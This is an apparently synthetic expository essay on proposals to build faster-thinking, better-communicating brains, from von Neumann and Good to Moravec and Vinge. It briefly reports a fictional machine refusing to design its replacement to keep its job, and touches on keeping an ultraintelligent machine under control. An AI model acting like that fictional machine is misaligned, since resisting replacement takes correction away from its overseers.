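# The Singularity proposal to build or rebuild brains that think faster and communicate better

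## The claim and the speed of the brain

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast and too strange for people to foresee. Writers on the subject often start from the limits of the human brain. Its cells signal slowly and a little unreliably, the skull limits its size, and people can share thoughts only through speech, writing and gesture. These limits motivate the proposal to alter the brain, or build new brains, so that they run faster, compute more precisely and exchange information faster.

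In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave "singularity" its usual modern sense. He considered the arrival of minds better than human ones essential. Without them, he thought, faster technology would bring only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also expected such minds to create still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter time scale. The statistician I. J. Good had described this process in the 1960s as an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines produce ever more capable successors. A singularity could occur without an intelligence explosion, since a society of very fast human-level thinkers might become unrecognisable within a year even if none of them worked out how to build a better mind.

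### Altering brains and building them

Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that person and machine count as one superhuman intelligence, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification. The term now usually means raising people's abilities through biology as well as tools and interfaces, as opposed to building a separate artificial intelligence.

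People can try to alter a living brain with drugs, genetic selection or electrodes. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, writes signals to it, or does both. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than creating an artificial mind, because the hardest development problems are already solved in a human being, while the designer of an artificial mind has to understand what a mind is and then build one.

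Building a new brain can mean designing an AI system from scratch or copying an existing brain. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, not only its outputs, so a program that merely wrote convincing letters in a dead man's style would not qualify. Making an emulation would require at least a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. It would also require knowing what each neuron and connection does.

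Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-level mind run faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is also better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight.

### What has to be true

The proposal rests on a chain of four assumptions, which its advocates do not always state separately.

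1. Components keep improving. Vinge relied on the steady growth of computer hardware over the preceding decades.
2. Engineers can put the improvement into a brain, or use it to replace one. A faster transistor does nothing for a neuron. An implant can at best hand a brain the results of fast computation done elsewhere, while an emulation inherits the speed of its hardware, provided that someone can make an emulation at all.
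3. Faster parts give faster thought.
4. Faster thought and wider channels give better results. This fails wherever there is a bottleneck, a step that does not speed up when thinking does and so limits the gain for the whole task. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still waits for the reaction.

Progress in chips supports the claim about components but not the other three. Most of the popular calculations are also about components, and they start from a few facts about neurons.

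### How fast neurons fire

A neuron signals by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse down its axon, the fibre that connects it to other cells. The standard figures for comparing neurons with electronics come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014); AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Bostrom wrote that neurons peak at about 200 firings a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Whatever the brain does in under a second therefore cannot take much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen, so it has to do many things in parallel. He added that neurons are less reliable than transistors, so a noisy system must use several elements to encode a single bit. The promise of more precise computation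 is based on this difference in reliability.

The 200 Hz figure is a reasonable round number, but some neurons can fire faster. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They injected increasing current into 92 fast-spiking neurons, inhibitory cells that help to time the activity of their neighbours, until the pulses began to collapse. On average these cells could sustain 338 Hz over half a second, and the shortest gap between two pulses corresponded to 453 Hz. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* tells general readers that even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times a second, a figure that is too low by a factor of three or more.

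For other cells, 200 Hz looks too high. In *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, researchers stimulated brain slices from young epilepsy patients and found that pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, kept up with 20 pulses a second but not with 50 or 100. Fast-spiking cells fired at all of these rates. Slices under artificial current are quite different from a thinking brain, but no plausible correction to the 200 Hz figure would change a ratio of ten million by much.

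### How fast signals travel, and what the skull allows

Bostrom says axons carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, used electrodes that surgeons had placed on the brains of 74 epilepsy patients aged 4 to 51. They sent a pulse into one spot, timed the response at another and divided the length of the connecting fibres by the delay. In adults, signals travelled at about 3 to 6 metres a second between distant areas and only 2 to 3 between neighbouring folds. The delay includes the time the receiving cells take to respond, so the axons themselves must be somewhat faster. Even so, long-distance signals in the cortex seem to travel at a few per cent of the textbook maximum of 120 metres a second.

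The size of the skull partly limits how fast brain signals travel. An axon with an insulating sheath conducts signals at a speed roughly proportional to its thickness, and human axons range from 0.16 to 9 micrometres across. As van Blooijs and colleagues point out, the skull has space for only a few of the thick ones. A larger brain could fit more of them, but its signals would have farther to travel.

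Cranial volume and metabolism also limit the human brain to somewhat under 100 billion neurons, and Bostrom suggested that cooling and development time may matter for larger brains too. He calculated that if a signal must travel between any two points and back within 10 milliseconds, axons conducting at 120 metres a second allow a brain of about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly eighty times the volume of a human one. Electronic signals would allow a system the size of a dwarf planet. But in the adults that van Blooijs and colleagues measured, signals typically needed 20 to 30 milliseconds for a single crossing, so a real cortex already misses the 10-millisecond target.

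### How much speech carries

Bandwidth is the rate at which information passes between minds, or between a brain and a machine, in bits per second. For speech there is a good measurement. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading 15 short texts with closely matched meanings. From separate written material they estimated how hard each language makes it to predict a syllable from the one before it. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organisation, explains the unit: 5 bits amount to a choice among 32 possible syllables and 8 bits to a choice among 256. The rate is then a simple product:

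information rate = bits per syllable × syllables per second

A syllable carries 8.0 bits of information in Vietnamese and 4.8 in Basque, but speakers of denser languages say fewer syllables per second, so the languages convey information at similar rates. The mean rate was 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10, and the average speaking speed was 6.63 syllables per second.

The figure is less precise than its decimal places imply. The readers knew their texts, and the researchers left out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, so ordinary conversation probably conveys information more slowly. Listeners can also use the meaning of a sentence to predict more than they could from the last syllable alone, which lowers the true information content. However, the measure leaves out facial expressions and gestures, which also convey information. A safe estimate is a few tens of bits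 per second.

What holds languages near this rate matters for the proposal. Coupé and colleagues suggest that a dense language spoken fast would cost speakers more effort in articulation and planning, and might overrun what listeners can process. If they are right, some of the limit lies in the brains at either end and not in the mouth. A gigabit network link carries about 25 million times as much as speech, but fitting one to a person would not by itself help that person to compose or follow 25 million times as much. (One later estimate puts human behaviour as a whole lower still, at about 10 bits per second.)

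### Two worked examples

A signal travelling at 120 metres a second takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the span of a human brain. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and covers the same distance in 0.75 nanoseconds, which makes it about 1.7 million times as fast. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, rounds this advantage to two million. Real cortical connections carry signals at only 3 to 6 metres a second, so the crossing takes 25 to 50 milliseconds and the ratio rises to about 33 to 67 million. The usual figure therefore understates the machine's advantage, although it also leaves out the time real hardware loses in switching, which reduces that advantage a little.

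The other example concerns time as a fast mind would experience it. The speed-up factor is how many times faster a mind or simulation runs than the human or biological original, and the conversion is one multiplication:

subjective time = speed-up factor × outside time

| Speed-up factor | Outside time for a year of thought | What a 1 ms delay feels like | What one outside day feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
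| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 ms | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 second | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 10 seconds | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | 17 minutes | 2,700 years |

One million is a common choice of factor. Vinge used it when he imagined a confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its human masters. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since a thousand years divided by a million is 8.8 hours. In the same passage, a dropped teacup sinks towards the carpet for several hours at the lower speed. This is somewhat exaggerated, because a fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, or about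 75 minutes to such a mind.

These conversions assume that the whole mind speeds up evenly. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a spoken syllable would seem to last about 42 hours, and a colleague's two-second pause more than three weeks. Such a mind would have little use for conversation with people and would need either fast companions or work it could do alone. This is presumably why the proposal so often pairs faster thinking with greater communication bandwidth.

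Signal delays also mean that a single tightly knit mind could not be both enormous and a million times faster than a biological brain. To a mind with that speed-up, the 0.75-nanosecond crossing of a machine 15 centimetres across would feel like 0.75 milliseconds, slightly less than a signal takes to cross a biological brain along its fastest axons. If the same mind were spread over Bostrom's dwarf planet, the 10-millisecond round trip would feel like nearly three hours.

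### Components and minds

All of these ratios compare one component with another, and they do not yet show anything about intelligence. In Wang and colleagues' data, fast-spiking cells from the association cortex of monkeys reached 450 Hz on average, and cells from the visual cortex of mice reached 415 Hz, compared with 338 Hz for the human cells. The top speed of these neurons is therefore not what separates people from monkeys and mice. The role of conduction speed is less clear. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that it roughly doubles between childhood and adulthood, and adults do reason better than six-year-olds. But adults have also had years of schooling and much other brain development, so the doubling could account for much of the difference or almost none of it.

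The ten-million figure also leaves out how many parts are working at once and what each one does. If all 100 billion neurons fired at 200 Hz, which no brain does, the total would be 20 trillion firings a second, ten thousand times the cycle count of a single 2-gigahertz processor core. One firing may also represent a lot of computation. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* allows that one neural operation may take a thousand transistor operations to replicate. If those ran in sequence, the ten-million ratio would fall to ten thousand. Designers would recover much of the speed by spreading the work over many transistors at once, but how much depends on what the neuron was computing, which cannot be determined from its firing rate.

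## Brains compared with computers, 1945 to 1965

Scientists were comparing neurons with electronic parts long before Vinge or Bostrom. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer that would store its program in its own memory, as nearly all later machines do. He compared its arithmetic, control and memory units to the neurons that link parts of the nervous system, and its input and output to the sensory and motor nerves. He drew on work by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had treated the neuron as a switch that either fires or does not.

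Von Neumann compared the speeds of vacuum tubes and neurons in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he published in 1951. A tube in a computer could switch about a million times a second, while a neuron needed at least 1/200 of a second to fire and recover. That made the tube 5,000 times faster, but he lowered the figure to 2,000 because tubes rarely ran at their full rate. McCulloch likewise thought a neuron was about a thousandth as fast as a tube. One firing every 1/200 of a second is 200 Hz, the rate Bostrom used in 2014, so the ratio grew from 5,000 to ten million entirely because processors got faster.

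The fullest version of the comparison is in von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), an unfinished manuscript that Yale University published after his death.

| | Neuron | Vacuum tube or transistor | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react and recover | about 15 milliseconds | 0.1 to 1 microsecond | electronics, by 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| Volume per component | a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | neurons, by 100 million to a billion times |
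| Power per component | a billionth of a watt | 0.1 watts (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | neurons, by 100 million to a billion times |
| Arithmetical precision | 2 to 3 decimal digits | 10 to 12 decimal digits | electronics |

Von Neumann calculated a neuron's volume by dividing the brain's volume, about a litre, by 10 billion neurons, and its power use by dividing 10 watts by the same number. He then divided neurons' advantage in size by electronics' advantage in speed. The result meant that a litre of brain could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as a litre of 1950s electronics.

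He concluded that a large brain should do many things at once with slow parts, and a large computer should do fewer things at a time with fast ones. This followed from how bulky electronic parts were then. Transistors have since become far smaller than neurons, so chip designers can now use billions of parts that are also fast, and the factor of 10,000 is mainly of historical interest.

His warning about swapping serial and parallel processing has held up better. Some steps need the results of earlier ones, so they can't run at the same time, however many parts are added. A fast machine that works through a parallel job piece by piece needs more memory, because it has to store the intermediate results. For example, one fast processor can do the work of a million neurons only if it can store the state of each while it works on the others.

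### Low precision and few steps

The promise of more precise computation looks weaker given von Neumann's account. A nerve signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, usually between 50 and 200 times a second. A cell that counted incoming pulses for one second could distinguish 100 from 101 but nothing finer, so the signal is accurate to about one per cent. Von Neumann thought that any computer with a task as complex as the brain's would need 10 or 12 digits, and he stressed that no known machine could work reliably with two or three.

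Computers need the extra digits because errors build up over a long calculation. If every step in a chain of multiplications comes out 1 per cent too high, the result is 3 per cent too high after three steps and 2.7 times the correct value after a hundred. (Random errors would partly cancel.) Von Neumann inferred that the brain must use few steps in succession, which he called having little logical depth. His example was the retina, which substantially reorganises the image from the eye with only three synapses, the junctions between neurons, in a row. Language Log's *Brain Wars* quotes the inventor of the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, using the same point. He thought that the brain reaches many results directly, and that describing it would take mainly statistical mathematics.

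The nervous system trades precision for reliability. If a nerve drops one pulse from a train of 100, the message changes by one per cent, but if a computer drops the leading digit of the binary number 1000000, it turns 64 into 0. Duplication also improves reliability. Von Neumann worked out how in a 1956 paper on building reliable organisms from unreliable components, which Istrail and Marcus count among the outlines of his unfinished research programme. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three copies of a part each fail independently one time in ten, two or more fail together 2.8 per cent of the time.

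More precise neurons might not make a better brain. A brain that kept its present methods would gain little from a tenth decimal place, because those methods already tolerate noise and the senses supply only two or three digits. Precise parts would help with long, exact chains of reasoning, which computers already handle well and most people cannot manage without paper.

Commentators disagree about what von Neumann thought made the brain so capable. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in a foreword to his book, called the brain a massively parallel analogue machine, meaning that its signals vary continuously and don't just switch on and off. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) accepts the parallelism but finds no strong claim in the book that analogue signalling explains the brain's performance. Von Neumann's book supports this reading, because he starts from the neuron as a digital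 device and adds the analogue features as qualifications. Whether the brain is in fact analogue matters to anyone who wants to copy one, because a copy of an analogue brain would have to reproduce much more than which cells fire and when.

### Good's essay of 1962

Von Neumann compared brains with computers to understand both, while I. J. Good wanted to build something better than a brain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of a baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science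 to follow, meaning progress far faster than ever before.

He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and that the cost would be very high, because the cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). But he allowed that he might have overestimated the cost, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. If each component did the work of a million neurons in turn, 10,000 components would be enough for the whole cortex, and computers of von Neumann's day already had about that many. But each component would have to fetch, update and store the state of a million neurons and their hundred million dendrites, which is the difficulty that von Neumann had raised about memory.

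Good also expected machines to communicate better than people. Human committees rely on what he called "the slow medium of speech", while machines could exchange information so fast that it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He left the method for the machines to work out. The two halves of a human brain offer a rough comparison, since about 200 million nerve fibres connect them and people normally count them as one mind.

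Good then applied the idea to world politics. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably decide at a summit conference to join into one, and this might lead to world government. He wanted there eventually to be a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He seems to have expected too much from fast communication. Committees are slow partly because speech is slow, but also because their members want different things. Two machines with opposed aims could refuse to merge even if they exchanged a billion bits a second.

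In a note at the end of the essay, Good worried that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, natural or artificial, might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", much as companies and countries can grow too large. That would explain why people in general are not much more intelligent, and why genius seems close to madness. He preferred more ordinary explanations: people often maltreat geniuses and madmen in their youth, neurons may already be as small as noise allows, and a larger head might make its owner top-heavy. These explanations are much more favourable to the proposal, since the weight of a head would not limit a machine. But Good did not show that they were correct, and larger brains could still be harder to organise, because the number of possible pairs in a group grows faster than the group itself (45 pairs among 10 members, 190 among 20).

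Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none. If there was one, machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the music and poetry would seem uninspired beside the work of gifted people. He hoped that "specially bred men and women" would then bring about an explosion in science and perhaps find a way to break through the machines' ceiling. Breeding them would be very slow, since a human generation takes twenty years or more, and Good did not discuss who would choose the people or what they might think of it.

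An editor of the volume also cautioned that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress, and that human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is no longer convincing, but the general point that faster thinking may not be enough to solve some problems still holds.

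### The intelligence explosion

Good developed these ideas into the argument that Vinge later took up. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives it in a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
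4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is fairly strong. If people designed the first machine, and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. The fourth step also requires the improvements to keep coming without shrinking too fast. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 on some scale, its successor gains half a unit, the next gains a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2. Good gave no reason to rule this out. His word "unquestionably" is justified only if an explosion means one large jump beyond people, which is already part of his definition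 of the first machine.

Good answered an objection from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He also tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggested a million times that for the machine, but conceded that "the sign is uncertain". By now he no longer gave 1978 as the date, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

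### Why speed would not be enough

Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, giving them a speed advantage over the brain of perhaps a million times. (Commercial microprocessors reached that rate in 2000.) He did not think this would be enough. He now put the cortex at about five billion neurons, each with 20 to 80 dendrites and thousands of synapses, nearly all working in parallel. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of parts working at once.

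Good guessed that a machine would need millions of parallel units to compete with the brain at recall, and his figures allow a rough check. Five billion neurons with a thousand synapses each make five trillion connections. If one electronic part can serve a million of these in turn, the machine needs about five million parts working together, which agrees with his guess. He thought recall was where the brain came closest to magic. A person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the 1960s could already store that many, but it could not find the relevant one nearly as easily as a person could.

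To connect so many artificial neurons, Good suggested giving each one a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of the connection. The machine would learn by adjusting the tuning, as a child learns from reward and correction. Good was right about the general design, since AI developers came to use large artificial neural networks on highly parallel hardware, though nobody builds them out of radios today.

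He said he could not be certain of this. The brain presumably uses many of its operations to guard against failing neurons. A computer with reliable parts might therefore need far fewer operations per second to do the same thinking, in which case a fast serial machine could be enough. His only objection was that leaving most of a machine's parts idle at any moment would be wasteful, which does not settle what a serial machine could do.

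If a machine had as many parallel parts as a brain, and each part were a million times faster than a neuron, the machine might think a million times faster than a person. The parallel parts would bring it to the level of a brain, and any speed not needed for that would make it think faster than one.

### Double the cost

The claim about cost was Good's reply to B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert who had said on television that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, because people could make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But if anyone could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation, and whether the claim is plausible depends on how the builders spend the extra money.

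Designers with more money might buy more artificial neurons. Good priced the simulation of a whole person at 100 billion dollars, or ten dollars for each of 10 billion artificial neurons, so twice the money would pay for 20 billion. But he also cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. The whale comparison suggests that extra neurons achieve little unless someone also knows how to arrange them, though it is not a fair test of machine design, since whales have no hands and their brains evolved for other work.

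Spending the money on speed would not produce a machine that far surpasses every person who has ever lived, either. A human-level machine that runs twice as fast does two years' thinking in one, which is useful but nowhere near enough. Two human-level machines running side by side at ordinary speed would do no better.

The best support for Good is his own example of the baby Newton. Newton's brain was presumably about as large as his neighbours' brains and used about as much energy, so whatever made him exceptional required little extra material. A small change in design can evidently make a large difference to ability. But an ultraintelligent machine has to surpass even Newton, so his case doesn't show what it would cost to build something beyond the human range. It also suggests that the main thing lacking is knowledge of the right design, which doubling the budget may not provide.

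The factor of two is therefore a guess without much support. The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it, because it needs only one ultraintelligent machine, whatever the price. The factor matters mainly for timing. If Good was right, ultraintelligence would follow human-level machines almost as soon as someone could raise the money. But if ultraintelligence requires new discoveries, human-level machines might exist for a long time first, though they could presumably help make them.

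### Helping people with machines

Until then, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the person supplying imagination. He thought chess players could already benefit from such an arrangement. Other researchers had made human-machine partnership a research programme, though they had rather different ideas of what it meant.

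The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby saw amplifying intelligence as amplifying selection. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he suggested that intellectual power may amount to the power to select appropriately, such as by picking the right answer from among many wrong ones. Picking one possibility out of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no decisions. A person might make a few of these by saying what would count as a solution, and a machine could make the rest, much as a crane adds force to its driver's small movements. Ashby insisted that the additional selection must have a source, so the machine must take in information that its designer did not supply. His amplifier could solve problems that its designer could not, which makes it more like Good's machine than like a tool that a person controls.

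Ashby's measure also shows that extra speed helps little in a blind search. A machine that searches a million times faster can work through only 20 more yes-or-no decisions in the same time. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a million-fold speed-up lets a program that tries every move look about four moves further ahead, two for each side. To do much better, the program needs a way to ignore most of the possibilities.

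In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers. He described people as noisy and narrow in bandwidth but able to do many things in parallel, and computers as fast and accurate but able to do only one or a few things at a time. When he recorded his own working hours, he found that about 85 per cent of his supposed thinking time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. If a computer had done this preparation instantly, he could have got through nearly seven times as much work (1 divided by 0.15). A faster computer could not have increased that further, because the remaining 15 per cent depended on the speed of his brain. Licklider accepted that machines might eventually outdo the partnership, but he expected the years before that to be intellectually the most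 creative in human history.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person's ability as the product of a system made up of the person, their language and tools, their methods of work and their training. To show how much tools matter, he timed people writing with a pencil tied to a brick. They wrote far more slowly, and he argued that a culture with only such pencils would have developed different habits of thought. Engelbart adopted Ashby's phrase about amplifying intelligence, but he thought the gain came from organising people's existing abilities better, without any single component having to become more intelligent.

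Engelbart also wanted the researchers who built the new tools to be their first users, so that each improvement would help them make the next. This feedback loop resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that Engelbart's researchers would have to learn each new tool before using it to build another.

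## The proposal takes shape, 1986 to 1996

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would need millions of parts working at once, and in the 1960s nobody could make them small and cheap enough. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted assemblers, machines the size of molecules that would build larger things atom by atom. He argued that assemblers could build electronic circuits more compact than a brain's, and that a brain rebuilt from such circuits would run about a million times faster than the original.

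### Drexler's million

Drexler estimated the speed-up factor by comparing the brain with electronics. A synapse responds in thousandths of a second, and the fastest experimental switches of the time were about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. A fast switch still can't respond until its input arrives, so Drexler used the lower figure of a million.

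He thought the whole structure would fit into less than a cubic centimetre. It would be about eleven times narrower than a brain, so signals would travel shorter distances and the speedup would rise above ten million. Heat might prevent this, so he also described a more cautious design that would run a million times faster than a brain and give off a million times the heat. It would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts, with cooling water rushing through it. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year. His arithmetic is right, since ten seconds at that speed equal about 2,800 hours of work, or 347 eight-hour days.

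The power figure is less certain. It is a million times the roughly 15 watts a brain uses, so it holds only if the parts need no more energy per signal than neurons do. By von Neumann's figures, a 1950s transistor used several hundred to several thousand times as much energy per action as a neuron.

A brain also changes its synapses as it learns. Drexler proposed putting a tiny computer and an assembler beside each switch to rebuild it, much as a synapse rebuilds itself. These, too, would have to work a million times faster than a synapse. If a synapse takes an hour to make a lasting change, the assembler would have 3.6 milliseconds to rebuild the switch. If it took longer, the machine's learning would not keep up with its thinking. The designers would also have to know the rules by which synapses change. Nobody has yet built an assembler of the kind Drexler described.

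### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Drexler's comparison gives a speed but not the amount of computing a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that amount in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article based on the book, starts the estimate from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other large part of the human nervous system.

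About 100 million cells in the retina detect light. Other cells average and compare their signals, and a million ganglion cells send the results to the brain through the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports about ten times a second on a feature of its own patch of the image, such as a spot, a line or a movement. Programmers working on computer vision had written software that did roughly the same job, and it took at least 100 computer instructions to produce each result. So the retina does the work of:

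1 million cells × 10 results a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

The Cray 2, then the fastest supercomputer on sale, had about this much power. Moravec scaled the figure up to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second.

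His estimate moved a good deal over the years. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had put the figure at one trillion in the 1970s by counting switching operations in the brain, and in the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion by scaling the retina by volume alone. (He recalled the figure of 10 trillion as coming from neuron counts, which by his own 1989 numbers would have given only one trillion.)

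Moravec found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a hundredfold uncertainty would shift his predicted dates by only about thirteen years. In 1989 he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty.

Merkle (1989), in *Brain limits*, suggested counting synapse operations per second instead. If 100 billion neurons have a thousand synapses each and fire ten times a second, the total is a thousand trillion, a hundred times Moravec's figure of 1989. Moravec estimated the computation needed to get the retina's results by any method, while a synapse count includes everything the tissue does, some of which may be wasteful or serve only to keep cells alive. His method seems the better guide for someone designing an AI system from scratch, but it assumes that the rest of the brain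 is like the retina. Programmers knew how to detect an edge in 100 instructions, but nobody knew how many instructions were needed for abilities such as understanding a joke.

The hardware came early. By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of these machines came near human intelligence. Moravec pointed out that robotics researchers could not use them, and that the vehicles he was then helping to build had about the brainpower of a guppy. But the episode also lends some support to the view of his old adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, that computers were already fast enough in the 1970s and that the field lacked ideas.

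### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec did not want people to be left behind by their own machines. He considered improving human brains by genetic engineering and dismissed it, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and he doubted that anyone could raise this to the billions of an electronic part. A genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He proposed to move the mind out of the brain altogether:

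1. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull under local anaesthetic and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The patient stays awake.
2. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing between neurons.
3. From these measurements, and a thorough knowledge of how human brains work, the surgeon writes a program that models the uppermost layer.
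4. The program runs alongside the living tissue on the same inputs, and the surgeon adjusts it until the outputs almost perfectly match.
5. The patient presses a button, and electrodes override the tissue's signals with the program's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent.
6. The surgeon removes the tissue, which no longer has any effect, and starts on the next layer, a fraction of a millimetre down.
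7. When the skull is empty the surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. The program, still running, wakes in a new one.

The gradual method is meant to reassure the patient, who never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. Moravec acknowledged that quicker methods might work as well.

The button is a weaker test than it looks because it compares signals over only a few moments. A person's memory and skills depend on how synapses change over days and years, and a model could reproduce a layer's present activity but get these changes wrong. Small errors may also build up, since a brain would take well over a hundred such layers.

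The procedure would probably also need a much more powerful computer than Moravec's estimate implies. He based the estimate on efficient vision programs that match the retina's results but ignore how its cells produce them. His surgeon has to model the signals among the cells themselves, because the remaining tissue needs those signals. This is close to what people now call whole brain emulation, and 10 trillion instructions a second may be far too few for it.

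After the transfer, the patient turns a control from "slow" to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. A dropped cup would then seem to fall so slowly that the patient could solve its equations of motion before deciding whether to catch it. Moravec saw that speed alone could be unbearable. He thought people would first have to delay boredom, then enlarge their short-term memory to follow longer trains of thought, and then their long-term memory, because a month of events would feel like most of a century. So even in Moravec's account, a faster copy of a person would not get the full benefit of its speed until someone also changed the design of its mind.

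Moravec also expected better communication. A program can be copied, and he thought that two copies of a person could later merge their memories, with each memory labelled by the body that acquired it. Different people might exchange selected memories in the same way and so share skills directly. This is much harder than merging copies, which start with the same wiring. Different people probably store even the same fact in different patterns of connections, so their memories would have to be translated, and Moravec did not explain how.

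### Vinge's forecast

Vinge's 1993 paper, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, brought these ideas together. Vinge saw the existence of four routes to superhuman intelligence (computers, networks, interfaces and biology) as a reason for confidence. But he also said that all except biology depended largely on better computer hardware. The routes are therefore less independent than they seem, since a halt in hardware progress would set back three of them.

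Vinge expected the breakthrough within thirty years. Because the science writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the hardware trend, and mentioned a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge thought the software would come later than the hardware, after many false starts, so machines might need substantially more power than a brain before anyone got one to think.

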